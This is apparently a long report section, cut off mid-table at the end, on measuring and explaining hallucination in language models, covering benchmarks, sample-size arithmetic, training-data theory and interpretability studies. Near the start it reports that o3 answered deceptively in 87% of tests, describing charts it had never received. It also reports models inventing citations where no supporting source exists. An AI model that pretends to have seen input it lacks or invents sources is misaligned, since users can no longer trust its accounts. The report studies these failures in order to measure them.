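A question can be unanswerable for reasons other than a made-up name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, compares GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, the company's previous reasoning model. OpenAI asked both models about charts after removing the images. o3 responded deceptively in 87% of cases, for example by describing a chart it had not received, and GPT-5 responded deceptively in 9%. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are unanswerable or omit essential information, o3 declined to answer in 44% of the cases where it should have, and GPT-5 in 53%.

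The improvement is very large on the missing-chart test and small on AbstentionBench. The missing-chart test closely resembles GPT-5's training, in which OpenAI removed important content, such as an image, from tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do them. The AbstentionBench result is probably a better guide to how the model handles other unanswerable questions, and it still attempted an answer nearly half the time on that test. *HalluScore* (2026) found that in Arabic, too, questions with a false assumption led all of the models to hallucinate, as did questions with confusing wording.

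### Wrong answers against abstentions

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) chooses subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database with roughly 118 million entries, and filters them so that common types such as people do not dominate the sample. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the answer with a description of the subject to check that the model is writing about the right one. If it is, the program checks the three facts. The benchmark counts abstentions separately.

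Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, each on ten runs of 150 questions. The first three columns below are shares of all questions, calculated from the published rates. The last column is the share of requested facts that were wrong or missing, counting only answers about the right subject.

| | Abstained | Wrong subject | Right subject | Facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 30.0% | 38.8% | 52.5% |
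| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 58.7% | 38.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.5% | 78.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 3.9% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 7.4% | 82.6% | 23.9% |

Gemma and Llama, the two small models at the top, described the right subject equally often, but Gemma described the wrong one nearly twice as often, while Llama abstained instead. GPT-5 mini was far more cautious than GPT-4.1 mini. Per 100 questions, it gave about 18 fewer answers on the wrong subject and about 32 fewer on the right one.

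Larger models improved more at recognising the subject than at getting the details right. The rate of wrong subjects among attempted answers fell from 54.75% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 11.91% for the larger commercial ones, while the rate of faulty facts fell by only about 25 points. Around 40% of the commercial models' responses that Robertson and colleagues checked for facts had exactly one fact wrong or missing. The last column counts omissions, such as leaving out someone's children, the same as false statements, so it overstates how much the models made up.

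The benchmark also adjusts accuracy for the difficulty of each set of questions, which it estimates from how obscure the subjects are and what kinds of fact are requested. It multiplies accuracy by the set's difficulty divided by the average difficulty. This is a sensible way to compare runs with different random questions. But the adjustment isn't independent evidence that obscure subjects cause errors, because Robertson and colleagues derived some of the difficulty weights from how well models had scored on each type of subject and fact.

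### Longer answers and later turns

An answer with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. The formula for this chance is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per claim and n is the number of claims.

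Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5.5. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports from OpenAI's system card that the model's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but the chance that an answer had a mistake in it fell by only 3%, because the answers contained more facts. The per-claim figure matters most to a reader who wants one date, while a lawyer who files the whole memo needs the per-answer figure.

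An evaluator can test the effect of answer length by asking the same model the same question with different word limits, say 50 and 500. Comparing different models whose answers vary in length gives weaker evidence. In *HalluScore*, for instance, Claude Opus averaged about 25 words per answer and o3 about five. Claude Opus more often mixed a falsehood into a partly correct answer, but the two models differ in many ways besides length.

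Conversations raise a similar problem. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations increased in later turns on legal, research and medical questions, but decreased in programming. They suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that between 3.7% and 20.5% of the incorrect references in the first turn of research conversations reappeared later. They attribute the decrease in programming to narrower follow-up questions, such as "fix this function". But the follow-up questions changed in the other fields too, so turn number was never the only difference. A cleaner test would ask the same question first in some conversations and third in others.

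### Supplied documents and other languages

Some large differences between models shrink when the models have a document to work from. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, Vectara, which tests how faithfully models stick to supplied text, measured hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. On this evidence, a buyer who only wants summaries would have had little reason to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

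Small models can misquote a text even when it is supplied to them. *SEER* (2025) asked models to quote the passages in a transcript that expressed emotion, and counted a quotation as an error if it did not match the transcript word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Microsoft's Phi4-mini invented or altered 16.3% of its quotations and Llama 3.1 8B 15.2%. When the prompt asked models to highlight passages instead, the rates were 5% or lower. Telling models to reason step by step made little difference.

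The evidence on the effect of language is more limited. *HalluScore* reports factual hallucination rates above 80% in Arabic for three models, including o3, but it uses questions that tend to cause hallucinations and has no matching English set. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) compares languages and attributes most of the differences in its results to the task and the type of error. However, it tests whether models can detect hallucinations in a text, and a model may do that well and still hallucinate often in its own answers.

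A better design asks for the same fact in several languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, describes how Anthropic did this for its model Claude Mythos Preview, using 12 languages and Google's ECLeKTic dataset. The facts come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so a model that learnt a fact in one language has to produce it in another.

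### Reasoning, and the rise from o1 to o3

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that hallucinations had increased on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The older o1 had a hallucination rate of 16%, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. The increase attracted attention because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many people expected this to make them more accurate.

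o3 was also right more often than o1, on 59% of questions compared with 47%. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% and o3 on 8%, and the proportion of attempted answers that were wrong rose from about 25% to 36%. That is still a worse result, but much of the doubling came from o3 answering questions that o1 had declined. OpenAI itself noted that o3 made more claims overall and said it needed more research to explain the difference. Willison wasn't sure that the PersonQA figure deserved dozens of headlines, since as far as he could tell OpenAI had published no further details of the test.

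The increase did not continue with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its reasoning version did better than o3 on every test in the table below. The figures come from OpenAI. The two models' results for the biographies are read from two OpenAI charts, one without browsing and one with.

| Test | What counts | GPT-5 with reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ChatGPT conversations, browsing on | Claims with an error | 4.5% | 12.7% |
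| Biographies, browsing on | False claims | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Biographies, browsing off | False claims | 3.7% | 24.2% |
| SimpleQA, no web | Wrong answers | 40% | 46% |
| Missing charts | Deceptive responses | 9% | 87% |

o3's rate is nearly ten times GPT-5's in the last row and only 1.15 times as high on SimpleQA. Even the same model under the same restriction can have very different rates. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a repost of a *Nature* article, gives GPT-5 without internet access an error rate of 1.4% on claims about people and places, but also quotes a researcher, Asai, who found that it got 39% of citations wrong. On the people and places, GPT-4o, which does not use extended reasoning, had an error rate of 1.1%.

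More recent results suggest that some reasoning can help, but that more is not always better. On the legal questions in *HALLUHARD*, GPT-5.2 made unsupported claims 46.4% of the time with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. The reasoning version of DeepSeek's model did no better than the ordinary one, averaging 76.8% against 75.8%. Higher effort also led models to cite more sources, which gave them more chances to make errors. GPT-5.2's rate was still lower at high effort than with no reasoning, although it cited 920 different references instead of 647.

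### Do errors fall where people expect them?

Users would not need an error rate for every condition if models failed mainly on questions that look difficult. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. In a survey, people estimated how likely an average person was to fail at each task, and the researchers put all the questions on a common difficulty scale from 0 to 100. They also asked the models every question in 15 wordings.

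Models were less accurate on questions that people considered harder, so human expectations predict errors to some extent. But users could rely on the models at hardly any level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4 in science, which was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of Meta's models reached 60% correct at the easiest level, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. Newer models improved mostly on hard questions and kept failing on some easy ones.

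Abstention did not make up for this. Early models often gave non-answers, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead. Zhou and colleagues measured wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, which is essentially the "hallucination rate" of AA-Omniscience, and found that this share rose as models grew. Models also did not abstain much more as questions got harder. In a second survey, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and many anagrams, where checking is simple.

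These results describe models released up to 2023. Zhou and colleagues did not test systems with tools or advanced reasoning, which they acknowledged might behave differently. In a later document, they collected dozens of similar failures by models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but selected examples cannot show how common such failures are. GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions in KGHaluBench, which is evidence that newer models do not inevitably stop abstaining. Still, the experiment with obscure and invented items suggests that models often fail to abstain where they should. Finding out whether the models of 2026 still make errors on easy questions would require a new test with the same scale of difficulty.

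### How many questions, and which conditions

Small differences in error rates require large samples. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard approximation for the number of questions in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

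where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risks. With 0.05 and 0.08 this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 questions per condition.

This report has discussed nine factors: popularity, field, answerability, length, turns, documents, search, language and reasoning. If each has only two settings, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and asking 1,055 questions in each combination takes about 540,000 answers per model. For the research questions in *HALLUHARD*, two people needed around ten hours to check ten responses. Automatic grading is much cheaper, but few evaluators could afford to test every combination even with it.

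An evaluator can reduce the number of answers needed by changing one factor at a time from a common baseline, which takes ten conditions, or 10,550 answers. Another way is to assign settings at random, so that half of all questions have search on, half ask for long answers, and so on. About 2,110 answers then give 1,055 for each side of every comparison. This is enough to estimate each factor's average effect, but it takes about four times as many answers to detect that search helps three points more on obscure questions than on common ones. These differences matter because a factor's effect can vary widely between types of question. Browsing cut o3's errors on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%, but on general concepts only from 5.9% to 4.5%.

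Asking the same questions in both conditions also reduces the number of questions needed. If a model gets 4% of them wrong in both conditions, 1% wrong only in the first and 4% wrong only in the second, about 430 questions are enough to detect the difference. This works for testing the effect of search or reasoning, but not for comparing obscure topics with well-known ones, because each requires different questions.

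Claims from one conversation give less information than answers to the same number of separate questions, because errors within a conversation tend to be correlated. Fan and colleagues' 1,500 claims per field come from 100 conversations. If the correlation between claims in a conversation were 0.1, those 1,500 claims would give about as much information as 625 independent ones, and the puzzling rise in GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from low to medium effort could easily be chance.

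An evaluator should keep the factors that could change someone's decision and that the user can recognise before asking. Search, a supplied document and an unusually obscure subject meet both conditions. The mathematical regularity of a relation does not help a lawyer, even if it predicts errors well. The evaluator can probably drop temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% in *HALLUHARD* at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1. If none of the nine factors matters and the tests are independent, there is still a 37% chance that at least one will appear to matter by luck, so the evaluator should confirm any surprising effect on new questions.

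### Tests and real use

One reasonable objection to benchmarks is that people don't ask questions the way benchmarks do. The same reasoning version of GPT-5 had errors in 4.5% of its claims in typical ChatGPT conversations and made unsupported claims 64.8% of the time in *HALLUHARD*. *HALLUHARD* deliberately uses hard questions, requires citations and defines error more strictly, and the model was tested there without search. A law firm could not predict its own error rate from either figure.

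Real conversations are a partial solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details and having the new model write a new final reply. OpenAI did this to estimate how often the model produced forbidden content, but the method would also suit hallucinations. Outsiders cannot repeat it because they don't have the conversations. The results also depend on which conversations are chosen. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions, but only 37.3% fewer in difficult conversations with known factual errors.

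Controlled tests and real conversations are most useful together. A firm can forecast its error rate by weighting the test results by how often each condition occurs in actual use, then check the forecast against a sample of its own past questions. Past questions alone won't cover rare conditions, however. If one question in 20 concerns foreign law, the firm would need about 21,000 logged questions to find 1,055 on foreign law, so most firms would have to write them for the test.

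## Why errors occur: telling causes apart

A law firm that finds its model less reliable on foreign law knows which answers to check, but the developer still doesn't know what to fix. Suppose the model gives the wrong year for a foreign court's decision. The year may never have appeared in its training data, or it may have appeared and the model would give it if the question were worded differently. A web page in the training data may have had the wrong year, or the model's internal representation of the decision may not distinguish it clearly from similar ones. The model may also have learned to name a year whenever a question asks for one, whether or not it has any information. These causes can combine. For example, a missing fact leads to a false answer only if the model answers instead of abstaining.

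### Tests that separate the causes

Asking the same question several times in separate conversations can help an evaluator tell whether a model is guessing or has learned something false. A model with no information about a birthday will tend to give different dates. One model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. A model that learned a false date from its training text will tend to repeat it. Repetition is weaker evidence than variation, though, because a model that is guessing may also produce the same date each time.

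Rewording a question helps to find facts that the model has learned but does not always retrieve. Multiple-choice questions also help, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it, but the evaluator must correct for lucky guesses. Suppose a model fails 100 open questions, then picks the right answer to 40 of them when given four options. If it recognised k answers and guessed the rest at random, then k + (100 − k)/4 = 40, so k is 20 and only about a fifth of the failures were failures of retrieval.

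An evaluator can test whether an error comes from memory by giving the model a document that contains the answer. If the error disappears, the model lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it. If the error remains, the fault probably lies in how the model processes the text. Searching the training data can show whether it contained the fact or the falsehood. To check whether the model tends to guess, the evaluator can tell it that wrong answers lose points and see whether it abstains.

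| Cause | Results that point to it | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never learned | Answers vary, stay wrong under every wording, and become right with a document | A learned fact that is very hard to retrieve |
| Fact learned but not retrieved | Right under some wordings, or when the model chooses from options | Lucky guesses |
| Falsehood in the training data | The same wrong answer each time, which also appears in the training data | A favourite guess that happens to appear there |
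| Poor internal representation | Wrong although the question contains everything needed, but right when it comes in another form | A mistake in reasoning |
| Habit of guessing | The model abstains once wrong answers cost points | An instruction that makes it abstain from everything |

### From writing statements to judging them

To explain why pretraining leads to falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid response with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. They prove that a model that judges badly must also make errors when writing, provided it is calibrated in a certain weak sense.

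The proof turns any language model into a judge. Divide all the plausible responses to a question into errors and valid responses, with "I don't know" among the valid ones. Then build a test set, half of it valid responses from the training data and half of it errors picked at random, each equally likely. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/e, where e is the number of possible errors. Let M be the share of the test set that this rule misjudges, and G the share of the model's own responses that are errors. Then

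G ≥ 2M − v/e − δ

where v is the number of valid responses and δ measures miscalibration. (With many questions, v is the largest number of valid responses to any of them and e the smallest number of errors.) For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention, so v/e is about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of the test set and δ is zero, at least 19% of its own responses are errors.

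The factor of 2 comes from the way the test set weights errors. An error that the judge wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/e in the model's output but a weight of 1/(2e) in the test set, so the model produces such errors more than twice as often as they occur in the test. Valid responses that the judge wrongly rejects lead to errors less directly. The model gives each of them a low probability, but a calibrated model gives its low-probability responses the same total probability as the training data does. The few valid ones can account for only a little of that total, so errors must make up the rest.

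The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses the judge accepts and the total probability of those responses in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were not zero, the model could fit the training data better by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted responses by one constant and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, so training should already have made that change. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than the calibration we expect of a weather forecaster. Even a model that picked uniformly among all plausible responses would have a δ of zero.

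The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no errors and that its questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where they fail. The calibration term, δ, limits the theorem more because developers can change it after pretraining. For example, the theorem allows for a model that never errs because it always abstains, since such a model has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues also expect a model that has learned not to hallucinate to be poorly calibrated. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model makes things up, but it doesn't show that a finished chatbot must do so.

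### Facts that appear only once

The bound is most useful for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat a birthday missing from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training. The model's judgements about such dates are then no better than chance on average, so M is one half for these questions and nearly every response that names a date is an error.

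A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training data. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird will be a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the pretraining data, estimates how often the model will face a question whose answer it has never seen. If the rate for birthdays is 20%, Kalai and colleagues conclude, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may well know the birthdays it saw once, which are used only to estimate how many it did not see.

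The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

G ≥ s − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. The third term shrinks slowly as N grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets. The bound cannot be raised much above the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is almost exactly that. It memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training data does and otherwise picks at random. For facts that everyone repeats, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is near zero and the bound is uninformative, which fits with models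 rarely getting capitals wrong.

Miao and Kearns tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. For the main experiment, they took film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year) and copied each one a random number of times. They drew 10,000 records from this pool and used them to train a bigram model, a very simple model that predicts each item from the one before it. The model then generated 10,000 records, and any false record counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

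The rise supports the theory's prediction that hallucination increases with the singleton rate, but it does not confirm the exact bound. A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration was at least 50 points. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration grew with the singleton rate, but they did not check the inequality strictly because the coefficients varied with the model and the data. The bigram model's design also causes errors. It chooses a film based only on the co-star, so it can put an actor in a film he never made even if the training data lists all his films. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, but their hallucination rate still rose with the singleton rate.

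Miao and Kearns then changed calibration while holding the singleton rate constant. They repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, which made the model overconfident about those facts. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, further on short biographies, and found that the models hallucinated more when the data contained more singletons. This is good causal evidence because the researchers set both quantities themselves, but it comes from small artificial datasets and doesn't establish the singleton rate of any commercial model's training data. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and his co-author Vempala, who devised the theory being tested.

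### Invented references and miscounted letters

Invented citations, the lawyer's main worry, do not fit this account. Authors and publishers want people to know about their work, so the details of a book or article appear on personal web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Something else causes many of these errors, although the theorem still holds, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with any error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, but they do not test this.

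A request may also contribute to an error by asking for something that doesn't exist. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues asked models for references supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of these requests, and on average a third of the titles in those responses were missing from Semantic Scholar, a large index of research. Training on more real papers would not help a model find a supporting paper if none exists. To test for this cause in legal memos, an evaluator could ask for citations on both points that courts have decided and points that they haven't. If the model invented cases mostly for the undecided points, the developer would need to teach it to say that it knows of no authority.

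Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor internal representation. Most people can count the Ls in "spell" by looking, but a language model receives tokens, which usually contain several letters, so it can miscount even though no fact is missing from its training data. An evaluator can test this by writing the word with spaces between its letters. If the model then counts correctly, the form of the input was the problem.

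Kalai and colleagues use the trigram model, an older type of language model, to prove that a poor design can make errors unavoidable. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are the same here, so it gives each ending the same probability in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. More training data would not help, but a model that could use the first word would easily get both right.

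### Searching the training data

When a model gets a fact wrong, researchers with access to its training data can look for the fact there. Ravichander and colleagues did this for some of the hallucinations they collected from 14 models. They call an error type A if the correct fact was in the training data, type B if the data contained a false statement or a true one that the model took out of context, and type C if the data contained none of these. An error can be both A and B, because the web contains both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya.

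The results varied by task. Some models had imported software packages that are not in Python's official index, and Ravichander and colleagues found many of the names in public text collections, from 38% (28 of 73) for OLMo, an open model, to 72% (21 of 29) for Llama 3 70B. But when models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was commonly in the data. When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the story.

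When Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents, they found names that were correct in context. Some referred to a file in somebody's own project or to a discontinued package, and others to a function within a larger package. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that most invented packages come from false statements on the web. Removing such statements from the training data would leave these names in place.

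Only OLMo's developers had disclosed their training data, so for the other models the researchers searched public collections that might resemble it. Finding a name in the data also does not prove that the model got it there. A programmer or a model could easily come up with `my_class`, one of the names on the list, independently. To establish the cause, someone would have to retrain the model without the matching documents and see whether the error disappeared. Ravichander and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

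Summaries required no search, because the text to be summarised contained the correct information. A hallucination here is a claim that the text does not support. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 such claims by the better models and found that 83 resulted from mishandling the text, for example by attributing an action to the wrong person. The other 17 added something from outside the text, and 11 of those came from one model, OLMo. Most of these errors were therefore not caused by missing knowledge.

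### Right six times, then wrong

The example of the senators' colleges suggests that models often fail to produce facts they had the chance to learn, but a fact can be in the training data without the model having learned it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested what three small open models had learned. They asked Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and each model answered each question six times. If the correct answer never appeared, they classed the case as ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they assumed the model knew the answer. They set aside cases where it appeared only some of the time.

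They then asked the known questions again with four different prompts. The table gives the average share of these questions that the three models now got wrong.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for factual and precise answers | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Written in the voice of an invented person | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| A story about a weak student taking a test, with typing errors | 5.6% | 11.7% |
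| Begins with three wrong answers to other questions | 14.9% | 20.3% |

Even a request for accuracy turned some right answers into wrong ones. Mistral, for instance, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but put it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for factual answers. Results for individual models ranged from about 4% to 24%.

Simhi and colleagues tried to repair the errors by adding a sentence that told the model to be factual and precise regardless of any errors in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors caused by missing knowledge. The difference appeared in every comparison. The two groups of errors therefore call for different repairs, because a prompt like this can only help a model retrieve facts it has already learned.

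The split between knowledge and ignorance is less sharp than the names suggest. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly each time would pass all six attempts 53% of the time if the attempts were independent. Some of the "known" facts were therefore probably ones the model usually, but not always, got right, and some of the later errors would have occurred with the original prompt too. Repeating that prompt a seventh time would have given a baseline error rate. The method also cannot classify questions that a model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

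### A separate set of questions for each cause

An evaluator can write questions that a model should get wrong for only one reason, instead of sorting errors after they occur. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 9,448 items in four sets. The set on missing knowledge includes questions about invented subjects, private information and news from after most of the models were trained. The set on wrong knowledge covers common misconceptions and people or things that are easy to confuse. The reasoning questions contain all the facts that the model needs. The last set checks whether the model follows instructions, such as avoiding certain words or keeping to a given length.

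Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. The figures below are what they call the hallucination rate, the percentage of the possible score that each model lost.

| | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 24.7 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 23.4 |

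Claude and Gemini have almost the same average, 13.9 and 14.3, but Claude did better on both kinds of knowledge and Gemini on reasoning and instructions, which is useful for a developer to know. The scores along a row don't show that missing knowledge is the least important cause of hallucination, because the sets differ in difficulty and nobody chose their questions to match what users ask. The last two columns also include errors that aren't usually considered hallucination, since a model that writes too many words or makes a mistake in a proof has not necessarily invented a fact.

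The labels describe what Wu and colleagues intended each question to test, but a model may fail a question for another reason. About 23% of the items on missing knowledge come from SciQ and PubMedQA, two published collections of science and medical questions, and many models have surely learned some of those answers. Simhi and colleagues avoid this problem by checking what each model knows before they classify its errors. Doing the same for *PRISM* would take more work but would make its diagnoses more convincing.

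One of Wu and colleagues' smaller experiments supports the idea that the causes are separate. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples) to reason through school mathematics. A developer who tested only mathematical questions would have seen an improvement, because losses on them fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. But losses rose from 43.2% to 67.0% on wrong knowledge, from 12.0% to 29.6% on missing knowledge and from 35.3% to 61.9% on instructions.

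### Teaching a finished model new facts

Fine-tuning can also cause hallucinations by teaching a model new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably a model produced them in repeated answers before fine-tuning, much as Simhi and colleagues did later. They then varied the proportion of new facts in the fine-tuning data. The model hallucinated more as this proportion rose, according to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). *Gradual Learning* (2024) reports that training on facts the model was already likely to get right worked better, improving accuracy on test questions and preserving what the model had known before.

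The researchers changed the training data themselves, so this is evidence of a cause, but it does not show how the new facts lead to errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes two explanations from later work. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. If those answers were all confident and specific, fine-tuning has in effect trained the model to guess. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. An evaluator could tell the two apart by checking whether the wrong answers contain names from the fine-tuning data, which would be expected only under Sun and colleagues' explanation.

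A model may also lose old facts while it learns new ones, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a mathematical "forgetting law". A model that has lost a fact entirely will fail the repeated questions just like one that never learned it. To tell the two apart, the developer has to test the model before and after fine-tuning, which a customer who sees only the finished model cannot do.

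### Looking inside the model

In all the tests so far, researchers infer a cause from a model's inputs and outputs. They can also examine the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see how the answer is affected. In one line of this work, which includes Anthropic's 2025 research on "known entity" features in its Claude models, researchers look for internal signals that a name is familiar. The idea is that such a signal suppresses the model's tendency to decline, so if the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing, the model answers anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found that misfires of this kind produce hallucinations.

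Nguyen and colleagues studied what determines whether a model answers a question or abstains. They used ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and three sets of questions that included some without an answer. They took the model's highest score for a first token that would begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference, or margin, means the scores favor answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

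The margin was usually lower when a question had no answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Still, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin that favored answering. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model fails to act on information it has. That may be right for many questions, but the margin puts about 19% of pairs in the wrong order, so it will also be wrong about some questions.

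To find out which parts of a model affect the margin, they attached a dial to each part and left the rest of the model unchanged. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the dials towards "on" in one run and "off" in another. The parts whose dials did not follow this push made up about 5% of the model in the median case. Parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than parts that promote abstaining, which often acted too late or too weakly to reverse the decision.

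The strongest evidence comes from changing these parts directly. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention-promoting parts by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. So the parts influence the decision, but amplifying them mostly makes the model more cautious about everything. A small separate program that read the parts' activity was better at telling the two kinds of question apart. It cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7% and made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone did. This is good evidence that the models contained useful information they did not use.

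When the researchers removed the parts that promote answering, the models mostly changed from abstaining to answering, the opposite of what the label would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, so removing them makes the model worse at telling the two apart. The labels therefore describe only roughly what the parts do. The study covers only questions that the model should have declined, so it doesn't explain why a model gets an answerable question wrong.

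Outside evaluators can rarely run experiments like these on the leading commercial models. Changing part of a model requires access to its internal numbers, and tracing an error to the training data requires that data. Companies generally keep both private. A law firm, for example, can only send a commercial chatbot text and read the reply. But it can repeat or reword questions, offer options and supply documents, which is often enough to choose a remedy. If the wrong dates disappear when the firm supplies the court's judgment, it should keep supplying it, even if it never finds out whether the model had forgotten the date or never learned it.

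## How far developers can prevent errors

An error is preventable if the same model would not have made it with some measure in place, such as extra training, a search tool or a filter that withholds doubtful answers. An evaluator has to run the model with and without the measure on the same questions to find out how many errors it prevents. Most measures also have drawbacks, which may be lost correct answers, needless refusals, expense or delay, and the evaluator has to report these too. For example, a filter might stop 30 of a model's 40 invented citations, or 75%, but also withhold 12 genuine ones.

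### Answering less and answering better

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives each answer a confidence score. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence into five groups of 20. (These figures are invented.)

| Group | Right | Wrong | Coverage if the model answers down to here | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
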